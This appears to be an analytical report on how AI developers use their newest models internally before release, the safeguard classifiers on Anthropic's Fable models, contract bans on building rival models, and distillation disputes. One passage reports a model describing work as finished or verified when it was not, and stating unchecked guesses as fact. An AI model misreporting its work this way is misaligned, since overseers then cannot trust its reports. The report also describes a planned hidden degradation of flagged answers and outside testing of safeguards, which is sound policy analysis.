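Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. On release, only selected organisations got access, and only for cybersecurity. Everyone else waited until June 2026 for a comparable model. For more than three months, then, Anthropic could use a model for its own AI research that other AI developers could not buy for theirs.

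### From internal use to general sale

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic lets its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview |
| March | A data leak reveals that the model exists |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and opens it to selected partners |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale, and the partners can upgrade to Claude Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Anthropic disables both models after a US government order |
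| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 goes on general sale, with Mythos 5.1 for vetted users |
| November 9 | Anthropic introduces Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

The February date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic worried that the model might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before widespread internal use began. The people who trained the model had presumably worked with it earlier, so six weeks is a minimum. The public first heard of the model through the leak, which Fortune (2026) reported.

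Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for participants. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

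Fable 5 went on general sale 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for it.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so it may have slowed the company's research as well as its sales.

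### How Fable and Mythos differ

Since June, each Fable model has had the same weights as the Mythos model released with it, but different safeguards. The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests on risky subjects. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 in Claude's app, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user. In the API, a flagged request failed unless the programmer had arranged for another model to take over.

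In its launch post, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch. In those sessions, Fable customers got effectively the same performance as Mythos customers.

The same arrangement applies to the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research by agents. It attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two vetting programmes. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

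Anthropic also sells a narrow service that runs on the restricted model. Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, and any company on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it. This is a service in Drexler's sense. A developer could sell pieces of AI research the same way, without giving customers direct access to the model.

For AI research, Fable 5's most important restriction is on building frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes classifiers that detect attempts at distillation and others that detect frontier AI development, such as building the software that trains a model across many chips, or designing the chips. Anthropic expected the frontier development classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI research. At first it planned to make Fable less helpful with the requests they flagged, without telling the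 user. After many complaints, it changed this within two days so that users could see when they were switched to a different model.

The block on frontier AI development may also have applied to customers who got Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and planned to lift the biology safeguards for selected researchers, but it did not mention lifting this block for either group. In AI research, the main divide therefore seems to be between Anthropic and all its customers, rather than between Mythos and Fable customers.

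### Whether the restricted model is better at AI research

In the spring of 2026 the restricted model, Mythos Preview, was better at AI research than anything Anthropic sold. Outside testers gave it and Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement what Mythos Preview found. They noted that the problem was unusually easy to check and that Mythos Preview judged the quality of its own ideas poorly.

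Anthropic's test of speeding up a small language model's training gave a similar result. Earlier scores depended partly on which processor each run happened to get, so Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware in June.

| Model | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× |

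If a classifier passed a task like this to Opus 4.8, the customer would get less than half the speed-up on average. But that average understates Opus 4.8's ability, because the model usually stopped after one round of improvements. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A job this small might not trigger the classifier.

The general release of Fable 5 removed most of this gap for ordinary AI research. CoBench, one of Anthropic's own research tests, gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer against the real cause. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Mythos 5 but slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, which belongs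 to a cheaper line. Anthropic's staff nevertheless found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work.

Before Mythos 5.1's release, METR judged it likely to be more capable than any public model. It was much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up small training runs, but below expert level at open-ended research. Anthropic put Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, on general sale when it released Mythos 5.1, so it had this advantage to itself only until then.

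In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also discussed two models, called only Model 1 and Model 2, and said it had no plans to release them publicly. They are better evidence of withholding than Mythos, because no version of either is on sale. But they could be experiments that Anthropic has no commercial use for, and their existence does not show that they are better at research than Fable.

### How much the models speed up Anthropic's research

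Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic estimated that this made its overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power. It thought doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

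These figures allow a rough estimate that Anthropic did not publish. Suppose the rate of progress rises with productivity raised to some power *e*. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles the rate, then

40<sup>*e*</sup> = 2, so *e* ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by 4<sup>0.19</sup>, or about 1.3 times. Six weeks of internal use would then have given Anthropic about twelve extra days of progress. Tadepalli's formula, in which the power for research labour is 0.55, gives a rate of about 2.1 and about 48 extra days. Both results overstate the lead that the delay gave Anthropic, because they compare Mythos Preview with no AI. Rivals could already use their own models or buy Opus 4.6.

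The staff's answers may also be too high, a suspicion METR shared with Anthropic in its assessment of Mythos 5.1. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated from the increase in code produced by Anthropic's researchers that AI multiplied their output by about 2.8 to 2.9. The estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when METR assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code. Even these estimates could be too high if AI writes longer programs for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

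Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day as before, though it said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Anthropic checked several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had reliably carried it out. Of 18 employees in another survey, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

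The most puzzling evidence is the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, its models' scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast around the time of Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the company split the trend. Anthropic asked the people involved how much AI had helped them, and attributed the jump to advances by human researchers. It did not describe the advances publicly because they were too sensitive. This explanation has since become more convincing, because later models have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point. A self-reinforcing speed-up would have pushed them further and further above the trend.

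Mythos 5 was strong at engineering but still needed supervision. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or verified when it was not.

Anthropic has published less about its overall research speed since April. In June it wrote that AI was well short of doubling the company's rate of progress, but it kept most of the underlying measures private "for competitive reasons". It also left many of the relevant indicators out of the public version of its August risk report. By September it considered AI a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress and had seen early signs of a possible acceleration.

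### Danger, scarce chips and competition

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of the danger of misuse, and there is good evidence for that danger. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them, with little human help. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed at a simulated attack on industrial equipment and could not break out of a properly configured and updated test environment, but many real networks are poorly defended.

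Later events also fit this explanation. Anthropic sold Fable 5 once it had classifiers it trusted. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around them and found none. The company has since allowed all Fable 5.1 customers to search source code for flaws, though it still blocks many other security tasks. Anthropic also chose to impose the April restriction, which its policy on catastrophic risk did not require.

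The evidence that a shortage of computing power kept Mythos Preview off the market is weaker. The model's high price suggests that it was expensive to run, and Anthropic could not have served millions of people as easily as a few dozen organisations. But a company short of chips can raise the price or limit each customer's use without banning every use except cybersecurity.

A shortage of computing power limited access to Fable 5 by making it more expensive for some people, but it didn't stop anyone from buying it. Anthropic included the model in its subscription plans for two weeks and then planned to charge extra for it until the company had enough capacity. Customers who paid by usage had full access from the first day.

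Google, a direct competitor, was among the first partners, which is one reason to doubt that Anthropic imposed the April restriction for commercial advantage. But the terms of access ruled out using the model for AI research, so Google could use it to improve security but not to develop its next model. The restriction would have protected Anthropic's lead even if nobody at the company had intended that.

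Anthropic also had commercial reasons to sell. According to Fortune, the company released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public, and a widely available new model would presumably appeal to investors. The timing could be a coincidence.

The block on frontier AI development is harder to interpret. Anthropic justified it as a safety measure, saying it did not want to help other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. But the block also slows down competitors, and Anthropic called the first version "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of its report.

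Anthropic's own use of the model for research weakens the safety argument. A post on Willison's blog (2026) proposed the opposite rule: the leading laboratory would stop using its best model for frontier research while everyone else got access. Other developers could then catch up, but the frontier would not advance. Anthropic can answer that progress there is less dangerous because its safeguards are better than its rivals', but this requires trusting the company's judgement of itself.

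Outsiders can partly separate these motives by looking at who gets exemptions. Security teams and biologists can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for work that Fable blocks, which makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists no equivalent programme for AI developers. The safety explanation would be much more convincing if Anthropic let rivals with strong safeguards use its models for frontier research. Until then, outsiders can't tell how much of the block is due to safety and how much to competition.

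### Release lags at other developers

Mythos was unusual mainly because it stayed restricted for a long time after it was announced. Toner and colleagues found in a January 2026 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that companies often use their newest models for AI research before releasing them.

Earlier models also had lags of several months before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023, about seven months later. Its staff used the model for programming and other work before the release. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024 and put it on sale 117 days later, on April 16, 2025, though the version it sold differed from the one it had announced.

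GPT-6 Astra went on general sale 28 to 46 days after the earliest date it is known to have existed. Willison's guess that OpenAI's staff got it in late July would put the lag near the upper end of that range. METR tested Mythos 5.1 over ten working days before its release, so the model existed at least two weeks before then.

These periods start from different events, so they are only roughly comparable. They suggest that a lag of one to four months is common, and that safety testing alone can account for several weeks of it. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 in the 105 days before Fable 5 went on sale.

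### What developers must report about internal use

The law gives outsiders little help in measuring these lags. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public cannot obtain those summaries through a records request.

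New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much of California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before selling it in Europe. The report should describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models. The public usually sees a summary at most, and a model that never goes on sale may fall outside the rules.

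None of these rules requires a developer to publish when its staff start using a model or how much the model speeds up their research. The public therefore knows mostly what Anthropic has chosen to disclose about Mythos, and those disclosures have gaps. For example, the most capable model in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was Opus 4.6, although its staff began using Mythos Preview that month.

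## Google's AlphaEvolve, an internal research tool later offered to cloud customers

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve resembles Drexler's services more closely than Codex or Claude does, because it has one bounded job, which is to rewrite a piece of code to raise a score that the user defines. Google used it in-house for at least a year before publishing the method in May 2025. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to pay for it since July 2026.

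### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a loop in which language models edit a program, a computer runs and scores each new version, and good versions become starting points for further edits. Suppose an engineer wants to speed up a routine that multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers). The routine cuts the matrices into 64 × 64 tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory, and takes 10 milliseconds.

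1. The engineer marks the lines that AlphaEvolve may change, such as those that set the tile size and the order of the calculations. The engineer also writes a scoring function, which runs the routine on test matrices and compares the answers with known correct ones. The score is the number of runs per second if the answers match, and zero if they don't. The starting score is 100.
2. AlphaEvolve writes a prompt containing the current program, some earlier versions and their scores.
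3. A language model proposes an edit, such as using 128 × 128 tiles.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the scoring function. The new version takes 8 milliseconds and scores 125.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the new version with its score, picks a program from the store and starts again.

Another edit might cut the time to 5 milliseconds by skipping some multiplications, but it would score zero because its answers would be wrong. The model can therefore make many bad suggestions without harming the result, as long as the scoring function catches them. But if the engineer tested only one size of matrix, a routine that failed on every other size could still get the best score.

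AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population of programs rather than always building on the highest scorer, because a slower version with an unusual design may lead to a better one after several more edits. In 2025 it used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. It can try each new program on easy tests first and reserve the more demanding tests for programs that pass.

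DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from its language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of suggestions. It can also use about 100 hours of computing to test one candidate, enough to train and score a small AI model.

AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that a program must be able to score its results. It therefore automates part of the build and run stages of AI research and leaves most of the deciding to people.

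### What Google found with it

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of May 14, 2025, and the accompanying paper reported these results:

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity |
| How a kernel used to train Gemini splits up large matrices | Kernel 23% faster, total training time 1% shorter |
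| FlashAttention, a kernel used in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| More than 50 open problems in mathematics | Matched the best known answer in about 75% and beat it in about 20% |

The two figures for Gemini's training fit together. If the kernel originally took a fraction *p* of training time and became 1.23 times as fast, the time saved is

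*p* × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19*p*

For the overall saving to equal 1%, the routine's share of training time, *p*, must be about 5%. The large improvement to this routine shortened training only slightly because the other 95% took as long as before. AlphaEvolve also saved labour, doing in days kernel work that had taken expert engineers weeks.

Recovering 0.7% of capacity lets Google do more work with the machines it already has. The website Live in the Future estimates the saving at $500 million a year, which implies total computing costs of about $71 billion. If Google's research computing also grew by 0.7%, Tadepalli's formula implies that software progress would speed up by only 0.3%.

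AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, which uses 48 multiplications, is separate from the faster Gemini kernel. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needed 49, and nobody had found a general method with fewer that also worked for complex numbers. A program can apply the new method repeatedly to larger matrices by treating each one as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which take five rounds, the number of multiplications falls to (48/49)<sup>5</sup> of what Strassen's method needs, a reduction of about 10%. The program may not run faster, because additions and moving data also take time.

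Google has since reported further uses. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists a circuit layout for the next generation of TPUs (Google's own AI chips), a 20% cut in redundant writing by the Spanner database, and a cut of nearly 9% in the storage that software takes up. Google measured these figures itself, on its own systems.

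### From internal use to general sale

Google had been using the scheduling rule for more than a year when it announced AlphaEvolve, so internal use began by May 2024 at the latest. On December 9, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for selected customers. General sale began on July 9, 2026. The release lag was at least 18 months for preview customers and at least 25 months for everyone else, far longer than the one to four months for most recent models.

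Some of that time probably went into turning a research program into a product. Google first kept AlphaEvolve in-house, but it gave up exclusive use of the method well before it sold access to its own version. The 2025 paper explains the method in enough detail to copy, with the main loop in six lines of pseudocode.

All Google Cloud customers can use AlphaEvolve through the company's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026). The announcements give no price. A Chinese trade report, *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线，提供"进化式代码优化即服务"* (钟, 2026), says that Google charges by the size of the task and the length of the search.

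Customers must supply a starting program and a scoring function. Software on the customer's side asks Google for new versions of the program, runs them and sends back the scores. In a Google tutorial, these versions run on the customer's own computer, and only the service that writes them is in the cloud.

Under this arrangement, the customer pays for testing. Testing 1,000 candidates for 100 chip-hours each would cost $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour, though cheaper early tests would eliminate many of them. A rival AI developer would also have to send Google the code it wanted to improve, which might discourage it from buying.

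Writing a good scoring function can be the hardest part of using AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use it for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their goals as early results exposed constraints they had not thought to specify. A customer who knows only that a system is too slow has to work out what to measure before AlphaEvolve can help.

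### What the customers get

Several early customers used AlphaEvolve for machine learning. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after the tool tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The advertising company WPP used it to search for better model designs and raised prediction accuracy by 5–10%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used it to search for faster kernels for the AMD chips in its Frontier supercomputer. Other customers worked on warehouse routes, demand forecasts and DNA sequencing.

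Google chose these examples to advertise the product, so they are weak evidence of how often it fails. They do show that outsiders can buy a tool that automates part of AI research. None of the named customers develops frontier models.

Customers who buy AlphaEvolve get the search method but not the improvements Google found for its own use. Klarna can look for a faster way to train its own models, but its subscription doesn't include Gemini's training code. Google's kernels would also be of limited use to a company with different chips. Google has, however, put the mathematical results in a public notebook, so anyone can check and use them without paying for AlphaEvolve.

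A developer can therefore sell a research tool and still keep most of what it discovered with the tool. If Google spent a year improving its kernels with AlphaEvolve before rivals could buy it, a rival that bought it would still have to run its own searches. Those searches might go faster, however, if language models had improved in the meantime.

AlphaEvolve runs a specialised search procedure on top of general-purpose language models. Novikov and colleagues found that the procedure could use any language model and that its results improved with stronger ones. So even though Google sells AlphaEvolve, it could offer customers a version that uses a public Gemini model while its own researchers run the same procedure on a stronger model.

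### The open-source copies

Other groups had built their own versions before Google offered the cloud preview. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, lists three open-source systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. A fourth, CodeEvolve, came out in October 2025, about five months after Google published the method.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. It also did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all three had the same settings and budget. Open-weight models gave good results for their cost, so users don't need to rent a model from a frontier developer.

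The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less reliable than the one among the copies. CodeEvolve's developers couldn't run Google's system under the same conditions, so they used Google's published scores, which came from older models. Mathematical benchmarks are also easier to reproduce than a kernel for Google's private hardware. Still, the results make it unlikely that Google has a large advantage in the search procedure.

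This part of research automation is therefore spread across many groups, as the market reading of Drexler predicts. But it spread through publication, before Google offered AlphaEvolve to cloud customers. A firm that runs an open-source copy on a rented model still depends on one of the few companies that build the best models.

### How much AI has sped up Google's own research

Google also uses AI in research beyond AlphaEvolve. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. Developers review this code before Google uses it. The article also cites a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, so even a leading developer sometimes gets research tools from a rival.

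Yet *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report Google DeepMind published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of producing better models, not just single tasks within it. The report also found that AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved.

Continued human involvement would help explain how AI can write most of the code without research going much faster. Suppose all code changes once took equal time, and AI then cut the time for a tenth of them to nothing without speeding up the rest. Engineering would be only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. The true gain could be larger because AI also saves time on changes that people steer, but engineering is only part of research.

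A month later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term much more loosely than Anthropic does, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

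Both statements can be true, because a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its usual pace if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Both sources also had reasons to favour the conclusions they gave. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, and a finding of significant acceleration would have made that harder to defend. A chief executive giving an interview has reason to emphasise progress. The October report is better evidence about speed because it assessed the question directly.

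### Whether modest tools are easier to sell

AlphaEvolve has probably sped up Google's research overall by around 1%, if its gains in training time and capacity are typical. With a speed-up that small, selling AlphaEvolve does little to help rivals and needs little revenue to justify it. In the illustrative model of selling and keeping, if rivals gained half as much as Google, sales would have to raise Google's research speed by only about 0.5% to protect its lead in the amount of research done.

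But a buyer can gain more than the seller. Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training code, so there was little left to improve, while Klarna doubled the speed of its pipeline. If an AI developer with less well-tuned code became 10% faster, Google's sales would have to add about 10% to its own research speed to offset that. The leading developers presumably have well-tuned code too, so a 10% gain is unlikely for Google's closest rivals and more plausible for firms further behind.

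Anthropic seems to differ from Google. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's model capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic is also more guarded, as its block on frontier AI development and its cuts to METR's report show.

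Even so, Anthropic sells Claude models very similar to those that speed up its own research, so a large speed-up does not stop a company from selling. Competition explains both companies' behaviour at least as well. Anthropic would lose customers to OpenAI if it stopped selling its best models. Anyone who dislikes Google's terms can run an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve or hire one of the independent firms that sell automated research.

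AlphaEvolve had a modest effect on Google's research and is easy to copy. Either fact could explain why Google offered it to customers, so this case doesn't show which one mattered. A better test would be a tool that sped up research only slightly but that nobody else could build. If Google sold that tool promptly, the small speed-up would be the likelier reason.

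## Contract terms that bar customers from building rival models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models that can help with AI research, and all three forbid customers from using them to build competing models. A rival developer can therefore buy access to these models but may not use them for its own frontier research. In the illustrative model of selling and keeping, an effective ban would lower *f*, the share of the speed-up that buyers gain.

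### What the three contracts forbid

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred business customers from using output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". The code a coding agent writes is output, so the rule seems to cover a training script that Codex wrote as well as answers that a customer trains on. OpenAI's August 2023 terms had almost the same rule (OpenAI, 2023). The current agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

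Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are broader, covering products as well as models. Customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", or help anyone else do so.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar customers from using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services" and from trying to extract the underlying models. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) were broader, barring users from developing any machine-learning models with its AI services.

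| | OpenAI (May 2025) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | Using output to develop competing models | Using the service to build competing products or models | Using the service to develop competing models |
| Training on outputs | Allowed for in-house classifiers and for adapting OpenAI's own models | Allowed for models that don't compete, such as classifiers and search tools | No separate rule |
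| Evaluation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of these contracts defines a competing model precisely, but Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives examples. Customers may use Claude's outputs to train tools that summarise documents or detect anomalies, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The page also prohibits using outputs "as training targets", which would include training a classifier on labels written by Claude. Anthropic presumably means this to apply only to competing models, since it lists classifiers among the permitted uses.

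The terms seem to allow a developer to test a rival's model on a set of questions, since testing doesn't build anything. Using the results to decide what to train next comes closer to a breach.

### How the terms apply to three buyers

Suppose a drug company wants to find every laboratory report that mentions liver damage. It pays for a general-purpose model to label 5,000 reports and trains a small classifier on the labels. All three sellers allow this, because the classifier doesn't compete with anything they sell. OpenAI's exception would allow it even if the classifier did compete, as long as the company kept the classifier in-house.

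The drug company may still have trouble using Claude Fable, even though its contract permits the work. Anthropic blocks many requests about toxicology and drug design in Fable 5 and 5.1 because of biological risks, and advises against using those models for drug development. The company would need a different model.

Suppose a start-up wants to train and sell a coding model. Because the model would compete with Codex, Claude and Gemini, their terms bar the start-up from training it on their answers or using them to write its training software. The start-up can sell a coding assistant that runs on a rented OpenAI or Google model, because those companies' bans cover only models. Anthropic also lets customers build products on Claude, but its ban on competing products could apply to an assistant that competes with Claude Code.

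The start-up could instead adapt an OpenAI model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI allows this, but the start-up's product would then depend on OpenAI to keep running.

A rival frontier developer can use Claude for work unrelated to building AI, such as payroll, but not to produce training data or debug a training run. These uses are hard to separate in practice. An engineer might ask Claude to speed up a program that reads large files, then use the program for both billing records and training data. Whether this breaks the contract depends on how the engineer uses the program, which Anthropic may never see.

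### Anthropic's technical limits on AI research

Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic backs up this ban with classifiers that block frontier AI development in Fable. It argued that relying on the terms alone would give an advantage to the developers most willing to break them.

The blocks also cover some kernel development, and Anthropic's developer documentation gives them their own label, "frontier_llm". The classifiers screen requests by topic, whereas the contract depends on what the customer is building. The classifiers may therefore block a request from a university group that sells nothing and allow a rival's request for help with ordinary debugging.

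*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, quotes the methods Anthropic first planned to use to secretly weaken Fable's answers to flagged requests, including changing the user's prompt and altering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Around 30% of those organisations' requests would have been affected if they used Claude about as much as the average customer, or about 3% if they used it ten times as much.

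The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics worried that academics could not measure the model's abilities or use it for public-interest research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objected that Anthropic was withholding new capabilities specifically from AI research, but acknowledged that the stated target was narrower.

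Anthropic apologised and made the blocks visible. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. Hidden ones, it said, can be narrower and ready sooner. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals.

Anthropic also cited national security, saying it didn't want Claude to help adversaries of the United States improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This is a plausible reason to block some customers, but it doesn't explain why the limits also apply to American universities and developers.

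### Cases in which Anthropic cut off access

The best-known disputes over access involve Anthropic. In June 2025 it sharply reduced the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a coding software company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and said Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity. News reports said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. In TechCrunch's *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf* (2025), the co-founder, Jared Kaplan, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that computing power was scarce and that Anthropic wanted to reserve it for lasting customers.

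Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude, apparently because a rival might soon own the company. It did not publicly accuse Windsurf of breaking its terms. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought what remained. Windsurf then regained full access to Claude, which suggests that the expected buyer mattered more than the shortage of computing power.

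Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access soon afterwards. *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (Robison, Wired, August 1, 2025) reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard in the industry, and said it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

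Anthropic promised that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety tests, and later that month the two companies published safety evaluations of each other's models. Both therefore considered evaluation acceptable, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had done more than that, and neither published enough evidence to settle the question.

On September 5, 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it doesn't offer its services, including China. A Singapore subsidiary with a 60% Chinese parent would lose access. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that such companies could face government pressure to share data and could use Claude to advance their own AI through distillation. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue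 in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, responded by offering to move Claude's customers to its own models.

This rule applies regardless of what a customer does, unlike the ban on building competitors. That makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also excludes many customers who pose no competitive threat, such as a Chinese-owned logistics company that only wants to translate invoices.

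### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is the clearest way to use a rented model to build a rival. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

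Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in talks that July, calling it a standard technique. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competitors, as Reuters noted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The officials' defence covers the technique but not the use of false accounts or the breach of contract.

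The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

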